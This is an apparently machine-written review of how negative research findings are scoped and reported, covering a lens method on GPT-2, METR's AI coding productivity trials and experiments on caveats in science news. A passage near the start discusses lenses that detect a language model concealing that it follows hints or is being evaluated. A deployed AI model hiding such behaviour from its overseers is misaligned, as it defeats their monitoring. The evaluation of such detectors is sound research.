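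The summary also reports that the gap on future tokens widened with scale, but the post's figures show that it narrowed. On the medium model, the Jacobian lens trailed by 5.0 nats on the first token and by 6.8 to 7.3 on the other four, compared with 8 to 9 on the small model. The gap now grew with distance, mostly between the first token and the second. The open questions section repeats the mistake and gives it as a reason not to expect larger models to reverse the result.

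Otherwise, that section limits the finding sensibly. It says that the result holds "within the scope we tested", that the largest model had 355 million parameters, that other model families need testing and that the logit lens is unusually strong on GPT-2. It also lists an untested application, deception by a model that follows instructions. But the section is much less careful about which task the result covers than about which models, and it never mentions that the measures might not test the paper's claim.

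One item on the list misreads a negative finding about one use of a lens as a finding about lenses in general. The item cites Belrose and colleagues as finding that an improved lens, the tuned lens, clearly beat the logit lens on only one of several small models. The supporting quotation, that results "did not generalize to other models tested", comes from an experiment on making models less toxic. Editing OPT-125M with the help of the tuned lens cut its share of toxic outputs from 50% to 39%, compared with 43% for the logit lens, while edits to four other models had no significant effect. On prediction, Belrose and colleagues report that the tuned lens did better "across the board".

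An accurate headline would have been only a little longer, such as "The Jacobian lens predicts upcoming words less well than the logit lens on GPT-2 small and medium." The first open question could then have been whether the Jacobian lens finds intermediate ideas in these models.

### A control result described as chance

The practical claim needs a different kind of evidence, such as how well the lens detects hidden behaviour. Those results depend a good deal on how researchers score its readouts. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the lens had a median AUROC across four benchmarks of 0.531 with Anthropic's scoring method and 0.717 with an extended word list.

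A commenter under Nanda's review tested the lens on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that sometimes follows a hint without saying so. The lens detected this with an AUROC of 0.746 on new data. A baseline that only weighs word frequencies scored 0.690, and the difference did not exceed a margin the commenter had set in advance. The commenter concludes that the lens is "not yet proven better than word counter". This is the right wording because nobody has shown or ruled out an advantage.

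The commenter also reports that the lens does not raise the false alarms Nanda expected. The evidence is a control test that used the same questions without hints but kept the labels from the runs with hints, so there was no hidden behaviour to find. The commenter says that the lens "stayed at chance", with an AUROC of 0.591 and an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. But chance is normally 0.5, which this interval excludes. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses "near chance" for a score of 0.516 with an interval from 0.454 to 0.578, which includes 0.5.

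The comment does not explain the choice of word, but it may be justified. Suppose the model follows hints mostly on hard questions, and the lens picks up how hard a question is. The lens would then score above 0.5 on the control without detecting any concealment, because the labels would still be related to difficulty. In that case, the control score would not mean that the lens finds hidden behaviour where there is none, and a real detector would have to beat 0.591. The score of 0.746 would then be an improvement of about 0.16 over the control, not 0.25 over 0.5.

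The same reading weakens another of the commenter's results. After the commenter removed the model's reasoning text, the lens still scored 0.620, compared with 0.59 when a random passage of matching length was removed instead. The commenter takes the 0.620 as evidence that a signal remains without the reasoning. If chance is 0.5, that score may reflect a real signal, but then so does the control's 0.59. If chance is about 0.59, the score is only 0.03 above it and well inside the control's interval.

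## METR's productivity trial and its published list of non-claims

METR's July 2025 trial tested AI coding tools, not an alignment method. It is included here because METR evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and the trial produced a surprising negative finding that people were likely to misread. METR published the finding with a table of claims it was not making, and explained its wording a month later.

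### What the trial measured

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI for each task. When developers could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

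The developers defined each task before the coin toss. Some earlier studies had instead counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, and both can rise without anyone getting more done. METR's measure was the change in time per task:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Across 246 tasks, developers took an estimated 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the researchers corrected for this.

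For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. After the trial, they believed they had needed 80. The measured time was 119 minutes, with an interval from 102 to 139. Economics experts had predicted 61 minutes, and machine learning experts had predicted 62.

The developers took 19% longer, so they completed about 16% less work per hour (1 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 0.84). The common claim that productivity fell by 19% is therefore slightly wrong.

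Becker and colleagues also examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. The evidence was unclear for ten others and counted against the remaining six. They warned against relying on any single explanation, because the trial was too small to compare subgroups properly.

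### Six non-claims

The paper's table lists six statements that the trial provides no evidence for, each with a clarification. METR's shorter web summary includes the first four.

| METR provides no evidence that | Clarification |
|---|---|
| AI does not speed up many or most software developers | The developers and projects may not represent most software work |
| AI does not speed up people in other fields | The trial covered only software development |
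| AI in the near future will not speed up developers in this exact setting | Progress is hard to predict and has been substantial over the past five years |
| There is no better way to use existing AI that would speed up these developers | Cursor draws little text from the models, its prompts may not be ideal, and training a model on a particular project could help |
| Developers with much more AI experience would not be faster | The participants seemed competent, but far more experience could plausibly help |
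| These developers are not faster with AI on any tasks | METR estimates that AI did speed up some of them |

The clarifications help readers judge whether a limit still matters, which makes the table more useful than a bare list. Readers of the third, for example, will know to look for a newer test before applying the result to newer models.

Each entry in the list is a double negative, though, so a hurried reader could mistake "no evidence that AI does not speed up most developers" for "AI speeds up most developers", which the trial doesn't support either.

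The table also has two gaps. All six entries concern speed, so none covers the risk of generalizing from the developers' mistaken beliefs, although that finding comes from the same 16 people. The table omits the uncertainty in the size of the slowdown, too. The paper's abstract gives the 19% without its interval, so someone who reads only the abstract won't learn that the data are compatible with a slowdown of 2%.

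### Why METR kept the slowdown in its main chart

In a post about its approach to science communication, METR (2025) says it considered emphasizing that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" rather than that "AI slows down developers". Its researchers thought the first lesson was safer because the slowdown was statistically weaker, and they suspected that it might not hold for other ways of working or for future models.

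The numbers support this view. The lower end of the interval for the slowdown is +2%, which is close to zero, but even if the slowdown were that small, the developers' belief that they had saved 20% of their time would be wrong by 22 percentage points.

METR kept the slowdown in the chart for two reasons. Playing it down would have been right only if METR's expectations about AI were right, and METR accepts that it is often wrong. METR was also confident that it had measured a real effect in this setting, which "developers overestimate speedup" would not have fully conveyed. The slowdown was in some tension with METR's earlier finding that AI could complete steadily longer tasks, so omitting it would have favoured METR's existing view.

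METR expected many people to see only the chart. It considered giving the chart the paper's title, but that title didn't state a result, and METR thought readers would supply their own. So it started from "AI Slows Down Developers" and added as much context as would fit in the title and subtitle, including the developers' experience, the size and complexity of the projects, and the numbers of developers and tasks.

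METR included much of this context because many readers had misunderstood its earlier paper on task length. They took the paper to be about all tasks, but METR was comfortable making claims only about software tasks that a program can score. The paper discussed this limit at length, but METR wished it had been clearer in places such as the blog post. In January 2026, METR published a separate note on the limits of those results, including how its benchmarks differ from real work (METR, 2026).

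METR's reasoning about the chart seems sound. Reporting the measured effect with its conditions lets readers make their own forecast instead of relying on the author's forecast of which conclusion will last. But METR could have included both findings and the interval in its short summaries too.

### Headlines and later retellings

Headline writers had the most trouble with the first non-claim, about developers in general. Reuters' *AI slows down some experienced software developers, study finds* (2025) stays within it by using the word "some", and its first sentence adds that the developers were working on familiar code. Slashdot's *AI Slows Down Some Experienced Software Developers, Study Finds* (2025) reported that the researchers did not expect a slowdown among junior engineers or in unfamiliar code.

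Allwork.Space's *AI Tools Backfire, Dramatically Slowing Down Senior Programmers, New Study Finds* (2025) opens with the same words as the Reuters story, but its headline extends the result to senior programmers as a group. "Dramatically" is hard to defend when the confidence interval for the slowdown starts at 2%. An editor can evidently remove the scope from a headline even when the article is careful.

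Other writers stayed within the evidence by using "can". The Decoder published *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025). Newman (2025), whom METR had thanked for closely reviewing its work, wrote in the subtitle of the newsletter *Not So Fast* that AI tools "Can Actually Reduce Productivity". But "can", like "not always faithful", makes a weak claim, which would be true even if AI had slowed down only one developer.

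*Study finds AI tools made open source software developers 19 percent slower* (Orland, 2025) gave the size of the effect and used the past tense, which suits a finding about particular people, but it left out how experienced the developers were. The Register's headline, *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they’re faster*, generalized the most, since it used the present tense and didn't limit the claim to any group of developers. A blogger who reposted that story wanted it in the news feeds of chief executives who hope to cut their workforces "someday". This comes close to the inference that METR disclaimed in its third non-claim, since a trial of early-2025 tools is weak evidence about later ones.

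Readers respected the second non-claim, about other fields, more closely. *The effect of AI tools on coding*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, asks what the result implies for other uses of AI without claiming an answer. One commenter says only that they expect serious writers would also slow down.

Some of the loose wording came from METR itself. One sentence of its web summary gives the 19% figure and ends "AI makes them slower". The next sentence calls the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI "in one relevant setting". *Study on AI Coding Tools* (Tsai, 2025) quotes both sentences. *AI makes them slower* (cocoaphony, 2025) takes its title from the end of the first, so "them" no longer refers to anyone in particular. METR had avoided this problem in its one-sentence summary of its chain-of-thought study by including the condition with the result.

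A year later, some headlines still left out the trial's scope. A user's July 2026 post on Sina is titled *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* ("AI coding causes a 19% drop in developers' efficiency"). The text describes the 16 developers and their old, complex projects and adds that future tools may do better, but it doesn't mention the newer data METR had published five months earlier.

### Correcting others, and explaining the result away

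Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, summed up the first day's reaction as "clearly wrong" on Twitter and "I told you so" on Bluesky. The summary is partly a joke, but it describes both the dismissal and the inflation of the result quite well.

*Reading the METR Productivity Study* (arefiva, 2026) uses METR's caveats to dispute a claim common in comment sections, that AI slows experienced developers down. The post points to METR's table of what its results do not demonstrate, and quotes METR's statement that the slowdown does not rule out AI tools often improving productivity. That statement comes from the paper's section on key caveats, so the post is better evidence that readers use prominent caveats than that they use the table.

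Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, had good reason to exaggerate the finding but also reported its limits. *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think* quotes METR's expectation that the tools help more on smaller projects and with less experienced developers.

Readers can also use caveats to dismiss a result. In a blog post named after the paper, Orchard responded to plenty of people writing "I told you so" by fairly stressing the small sample and specific scenario. Orchard also objected that the result contradicted a month of personal experience with AI coding, but the trial had found that such experience is a poor guide to how much time AI saves.

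Willison (2025) suggested that the trial mainly showed how long developers take to learn AI tools. He cited the one participant with more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, who had worked faster with AI. Nate Rush, one of the trial's two lead authors, replied that some earlier studies had found speedups among developers with similar or less experience. Rush agreed that hundreds of hours of practice might help, but thought it more likely that several factors had combined. Willison accepted that picking a single factor was a shallow way to read the paper, but then singled out another, the developers' deep knowledge of their own code.

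The evidence for the learning theory later got weaker. According to arefiva, a second participant told METR that they had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial and had underreported it. That developer was slower with AI, and including them moved the estimate for people with more than 50 hours from a speedup of about 25% to about zero. The correction doesn't affect the fifth non-claim, because METR had said only that it lacked evidence that experience wouldn't help, but it removes most of the support for treating the non-claim as an explanation.

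### The 2026 update

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. It published the raw estimates in February 2026, along with its reasons for not trusting them (METR, 2026).

| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, ten of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
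| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither group shows a clear speedup. The main problem was that some developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

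In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. The average saving is 21.5%, but METR would measure 5% if the developer kept those three out of the trial.

METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the benefit. It also thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Other problems are harder to account for. For instance, developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to report how long each task had taken.

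The update also reports "a speedup of -18%", which literally means a slowdown, although METR meant that tasks took 18% less time. Saying that directly would have been safer in an announcement likely to be quoted out of context.

Some people then cited the update as proof of an 18% productivity gain. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected them by noting that METR considered the data too compromised to be reliable. The 18% was also the more favourable of two estimates and came from only ten people. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, put the speedup across the whole sample at 6%. Bowley overstated a different point by writing that developers "won't work without" AI, since METR thought this problem affected a minority of developers and tasks.

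The update seems to have reached some readers less readily than the original finding did. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) recalls that the first result was "all over the place", but its author found the February update only well after it appeared. Dubach, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, describes the slowdown as valid for its setting but "not a current verdict on experienced developers generally". This description is consistent with the first and third non-claims.

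### METR's later estimates

METR has since tried ways to measure the effect of AI on productivity that need fewer resources. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times. The post calls these figures a "soft upper bound", partly because people use AI for the tasks it suits and for extra work they would otherwise have skipped.

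In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. METR warns in the survey's summary that such answers are "not necessarily grounded in reality", and cites its first trial as a reason to doubt them. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about that trial.

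The same warning shows the effect of the omission from the table of non-claims. METR writes that its 2025 study found that "people overestimated" AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points, without mentioning that these people were 16 experienced developers. Dubach goes further and writes that the gap between belief and measurement "replicates". But in the survey, METR knew of only one study that had compared the two in the same people, which was its own.

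METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had probably more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He stated in his first sentence that the assumptions and conclusion were his own and that some colleagues disagreed. The simplest version of the calculation starts from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day. If coding had taken up half of their time, their total output would have risen by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa then tested the result against the first trial, in which developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code when they could use AI. Correcting for a factor of 1.83 lowers one version of the estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08.

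*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) bears more directly on the first non-claim because it studied ordinary companies. Across 718 firms, it found that AI assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to the amount of software produced. For agents, this was because code review became a bottleneck. These results would make a 2025 headline claiming that AI slows developers down look wrong, but they are compatible with METR's narrower finding.

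### Whether the table made a difference

Nobody observed how people would have read the same paper without the table, and some careful retellings have other possible explanations. Reuters interviewed Joel Becker, the trial's other lead author, who could have explained the limits directly. The paper's title names the period and the kind of developer, the chart included further context, and the main text has its own section of caveats. Readers like arefiva might have been careful without any of these.

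The breaches don't show that the table failed, either. The appendix could not have influenced a headline writer who never opened the paper, and the headlines might have been worse without METR's efforts. These examples are not a random sample, so counting the good and bad ones would not give a reliable rate. Readers would have to be randomly assigned to different versions of the same text to separate the effect of a caveat from differences in who chooses to read it.

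## Measured effects of caveats and wording on readers

Experiments on how caveats and wording affect readers have mostly used health and psychology news. Nearly all used positive findings, such as that a drug works or that a food raises a risk.

### From the paper to the news

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities with the journal articles they described and with 668 news stories. A press release or story counted as exaggerated if its claims were stronger than the article's. For example, an article might report that people who drink more wine are more likely to have a disease, while the press release says that wine causes the disease.

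| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories when the press release exaggerated | Share of news stories when it did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Non-human results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds ratio is the odds of exaggeration in one group of stories divided by the odds in the other. In the second row, 81% corresponds to odds of about 4.3 to 1 and 18% to odds of about 0.22 to 1, so the odds ratio is about 20.

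Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was therefore already in university press releases. The study is observational, though, so it can't rule out that press officers and journalists are each prone to exaggerate exciting research.

Exaggerated press releases were about seven percentage points more likely to get news coverage in each of the three comparisons, but none of the differences was significant. Sumner and colleagues correctly report "little evidence" that exaggeration increases coverage, since the confidence intervals also include an advantage of more than 20 points.

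*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized trial with 312 press releases from nine UK press offices. Before each release went out, the researchers suggested one of two edits, both, or only an irrelevant synonym change. One edit matched the headline and main claims to the evidence, using words such as "may" for correlations and direct causal language for experiments. The other added a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The press offices could refuse the suggestions. The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories.

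| What the news contained | Edit suggested or not (randomized) | Feature present in the final press release or not (not randomized) |
|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% against 52% | 60% against 32% |
| A main claim that matched the evidence | 62% against 60% | 67% against 39% |
| A statement about cause and effect | 15% against 10% | 20% against under 1% |

In the randomized comparison, the only statistically significant difference was in headlines, for the press releases assigned both edits. News stories based on those releases had matching headlines 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the control group and 49% when the researchers suggested only the change to the claims.

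The differences in the last column are much larger, but a press office that writes carefully may also differ in other ways, such as the journalists it deals with. The randomized comparison was weak because many press offices had already become more cautious without prompting. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that overstatements had fallen since the earlier research. About 40% of press releases contained a statement about cause and effect when the researchers had suggested one, and 17% did when they had not. If a fifth of news stories repeat such a statement, that gap of 23 percentage points should produce a difference of about 4.6 points in the news, close to the 5 points found in the trial. This rough calculation suggests that the two columns may be compatible.

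Even on the more favourable figures, four out of five stories left the statement out. The press officers interviewed for *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations* cared more about whether a caveat was present than about where it appeared. Its position may matter, though, because journalists have often said that few people read a whole article. METR avoids that problem in its chart by stating the conditions in the title and subtitle.

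Neither edit detectably reduced news coverage. Press releases got coverage 55% of the time both with and without suggested changes to the claims. For the added statements, 53% got coverage with the suggestion and 56% without it.

### How readers respond to a caveat

Caveats do affect the readers who see them. In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) showed 164 people short science stories. Some stories ended with a general caveat about the need for more research, some with a more specific one that also gave a reason, and some with none. On a scale from 0 to 100, the general caveat lowered readers' ratings of the researchers' confidence by about 14 points (0.90 standard deviations) and the specific one by about 19 (1.18 standard deviations), both large effects.

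Caveats hardly changed interest in the stories. To check whether this was evidence of no effect, the researchers used a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were more than eight times as likely if caveats had no effect as under the alternative the researchers specified. In a later experiment, 29 journalism students chose which of 16 press releases deserved a news story, and caveats made no detectable difference to their choices.

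Another experiment used caveats that made no sense. One story about testosterone and empathy ended with the "caveat" that testosterone also increased activity in a part of the brain whose function is debated. Readers still rated the researchers as about 6 points less confident (0.21 standard deviations). When the same information began with a phrase such as "In an exciting development", ratings did not fall.

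Readers seem to react partly to the mere presence of a caveat. Bott and colleagues take this as encouragement to include caveats that readers may not fully understand, but for a negative finding it is also a warning. They asked readers how confident or cautious the researchers were, not what the finding covered. Suppose a critic writes that a probe failed on one model and adds a caveat about other models. Some readers might correctly limit the finding to that model, while others might just trust the whole critique less. Both responses would lower the rating that Bott and colleagues measured, although the first keeps readers from overgeneralizing the finding and the second makes them more likely to dismiss it.

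Hedged wording can also make readers less likely to share or trust posts about research. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 2.2 million Twitter posts about research. For the same user, a post that was one standard deviation more uncertain received about 4% fewer retweets. The paper also reports an experiment in which 292 people were shown certain and uncertain versions of ten posts, all written by ChatGPT. Readers were less willing to share the uncertain versions (by 0.22 standard deviations) and trusted them less (by 0.39).

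The experiment compared extreme wordings. In one pair, a study either "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic "significantly enhances" protein absorption or "suggests" that it "might potentially" do so. The first version overclaims and the second hedges three times. A plain statement followed by one limit, which is closer to what Bott and colleagues tested, might not have the same drawback.

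Expressing uncertainty in numbers may reduce readers' trust less than expressing it in words. Stavrova and colleagues summarize earlier experiments in which telling people that an unemployment estimate could be "somewhat higher or lower" reduced their trust in it. Such effects were small and mostly limited to verbal expressions of uncertainty, while numerical ranges reduced trust little. On this evidence, METR could have included its interval in the abstract with little loss of trust.

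*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 48 experiments and described the evidence as apparently mixed. The effect may also depend on who discloses the uncertainty. *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, by Torres Vera, summarizes a 2022 study by Chelsea Ratcliff and Rebekah Wicke in which describing research as certain or uncertain had little effect on trust, but readers saw researchers as more objective when the researchers disclosed the uncertainty themselves. This is a modest reason for authors to state the limits of their work before a critic does.

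### General statements and the past tense

A writer can also limit a claim by changing its wording instead of adding a caveat. "Statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" is a generic, a statement about a whole category with no indication of how many of its members it covers. "Statins reduced the risk" describes what happened in a study. DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues examined nearly 1,150 psychology articles from 2015 and 2016, and according to UC Santa Cruz (2019), 89% of the research summaries contained generics. In a later summary of the work, DeJesus, Callanan and Gelman report that these subtle differences in wording affected how important readers thought the findings were.

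In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) measured several effects of wording. They wrote each of 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). They collected ratings on five-point scales from 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and two language models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

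| Rating | Past tense compared with generic | Hedged compared with generic |
|---|---|---|
| How broadly the finding applies | −0.36 | −0.30 |
| How credible it is | +0.05 | −0.14 |
| How likely the rater is to read more, share it or use it | −0.05 | −0.07 |

The past tense made findings seem narrower without making them less credible. This is close to what a negative finding needs, since "the probe missed most of the lies" should limit the claim without casting doubt on the result. The effect was modest, about a third of a point, and the average included experts and language models, so the effect on lay readers alone could be different. Naming the people or models studied would probably limit the claim more, but the experiment changed only the form of the sentence and did not test this.

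Laypeople judged generic statements to apply more broadly than most scientists did. A researcher who writes "chains of thought are unfaithful" may therefore expect readers to infer limits that only colleagues would infer. Language models judged generic statements to apply even more broadly than laypeople did, which matters because many people now learn about research from AI summaries.

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek, made claims broader than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalization compared with summaries written by people. Models still overgeneralized when asked to be accurate.

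Those models are now old, and the 2026 study tested newer ones on rating sentences, not on summarizing papers. The models of late 2026 may be better or worse at preserving a finding's limits. An author can easily check by asking a few current models to summarize a draft and seeing whether the summaries keep the stated scope.

### Null results and failed replications

Researchers can be biased against null results. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Felix Chopra and colleagues (2024) showed about 500 economists descriptions of studies, varying whether the main result was null or statistically significant. The economists rated the studies with null results as less publishable, less important and lower in quality. They also rated the estimates as less precise, although the sample size and precision were the same. The penalty was larger when the descriptions gave p-values instead of standard errors.

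This penalty would probably not apply to negative findings that report a large effect, such as a probe missing 99% of attacks in long prompts. It is more likely to affect a finding that a method has no demonstrated advantage over a baseline. An author who expects reviewers to dismiss such a finding has a reason to overstate it as "the method does not work", which sounds more like a discovery. Reporting the difference with its standard error may reduce both the penalty and the temptation to overstate.

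Researchers may also keep citing a result favourably after a strong negative finding contradicts it. Tom Hardwicke and colleagues (2021) studied citations of four psychology findings after large multi-laboratory replications had strongly contradicted them. Favourable citations of the original studies fell only slightly, and most articles that cited an original did not mention the replication. Of the articles that cited both and still treated the original favourably, about half explicitly defended it.

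Four cases can't establish a general rate of dismissal, but they are better evidence that it happens than the few papers citing the disputed RLHF study. Bowman's examples show that authors can also be slow to drop an outdated negative finding.

### An audit of interpretability papers

The closest evidence from AI research concerns how authors write, not how readers respond. For *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) rated 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of models. They compared the strength of each claim with the strength of its method on a ladder of three rungs:

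1. Association: certain activations tend to occur when a model refuses a request.
2. Intervention: changing those activations changes how often the model refuses.
3. Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, the model would have refused if the activations had been different. The raters also placed claims that a component is necessary, or is the only one responsible, on this rung.

A claim counted as potentially overstated if its wording was on a higher rung than its method. For example, if an experiment shows that changing some components changes a model's behaviour, calling those components "the circuit" for the behaviour is potentially overstated, because other components might also produce it.

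By the main count, 53.5% of the claims were potentially overstated, with an interval of roughly 44% to 63%. This fell to 47.0% when the researchers excused cases that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit". However, a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, produced the main ratings with human oversight, and people checked 43 of the claims against the original papers. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then rated all the claims separately, and their figures ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. With a fixed prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 gave 41.9%, well below its earlier figure.

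Joshi and colleagues call 47% to 54% the "robust conclusion", a range that is too narrow given how much the raters disagreed. The raters may also have been too strict. Peters and colleagues found that language models interpret general statements more broadly than people do, so a model might classify as an overstatement what a human specialist would read as ordinary shorthand.

The audit can't show whether caveats help, because the researchers deliberately gave no credit for them. They rated "may encode" as if it said "encodes" and ignored qualifications elsewhere in the paper. The ladder measures the strength of causal claims, not their breadth, so a paper that generalized from one model to all models could still get a perfect score. The researchers explicitly state that the rate "should not be cited as evidence that mechanistic interpretability findings are untrustworthy".

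Their own summary of another negative finding is looser. They cite Kantamneni and colleagues for the claim that SAE probes "fail under distribution shift", although the study mainly found that these probes had no meaningful advantage over ordinary probes. They add in a footnote that this is a reason to improve SAEs, not discard them.

### Two checklists for authors

Joshi and colleagues offer a checklist with seven entries for authors to complete:

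1. What they measured.
2. Which rung their method reaches.
3. Which rung their claim requires.
4. Whether the method reaches at least as high as the claim. If not, they should strengthen the method or weaken the claim.
5. Which alternative explanations they have not ruled out.
6. What they varied to test whether the result is robust.
7. What the result applies to, "and not beyond".

The checklist's last entry is a statement of scope, and its example is limited to one model, one language and one grammatical task. If the GPT-2 post on the Jacobian lens had followed this entry, it might have named the task. The checklist has no entry for effect size, baseline or residual signal, so a critic could complete it and still leave readers thinking a method is useless.

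The checklist also conflicts with the audit over the word "encodes". It gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association, which a probe can support, but the audit's instructions to raters put "encodes" on the highest rung. An author could therefore follow the checklist correctly and still be rated as overstating the result.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asks authors in its checklist to discuss the limitations of their work. It addresses their fear of disclosing them by saying that reviewers will be instructed not to penalize honesty about limitations. The null result penalty suggests that reviewers need this instruction, but doesn't show that it works. Researchers could test the instruction by sending reviewers the same paper with and without a frank account of its limitations.

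### How far the evidence transfers

These studies tested only one of the four main practices for stating the scope of a negative finding.

| Practice | Tested directly in these studies? | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Caveat | Yes | Bott and colleagues on readers, Adams and colleagues on news stories |
| List of non-claims | No | Single sentences stating what a study could not show |
| Effect size | No | Studies of numerical ranges, and of standard errors compared with p-values |
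| Residual signal | No | None |

The trial by Adams and colleagues provides some evidence on non-claims, because it included what was effectively one, a statement that an observational study could not show, for example, whether wine was the cause of drinkers' higher cancer risk. The trial measured how often news stories repeated such statements, but not whether readers understood them or whether a list of six non-claims would work better than a single sentence.

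The findings about news probably apply fairly well to a study like METR's, which reached the public through journalists. They are less relevant to specialists arguing on a forum, where authors write their own headlines and many readers can open the paper. Specialists may also need less help with general statements, since scientists interpreted these more narrowly than laypeople did. But psychologists often misread non-significant results in their own articles, which is a reason not to rely on expertise.

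The biggest gap is between positive and negative findings. A caveat in a story that a food causes cancer makes readers more cautious about a potentially alarming claim, but the same caveat in a critique reporting that a safety method fails may reassure people who already use the method. An experiment would need to measure both whether readers overgeneralize the failure and whether they dismiss it. For example, it could give AI researchers different versions of the same critique, then ask how they expect the method to perform on an untested model and whether they would still rely on it under the conditions in which it failed.
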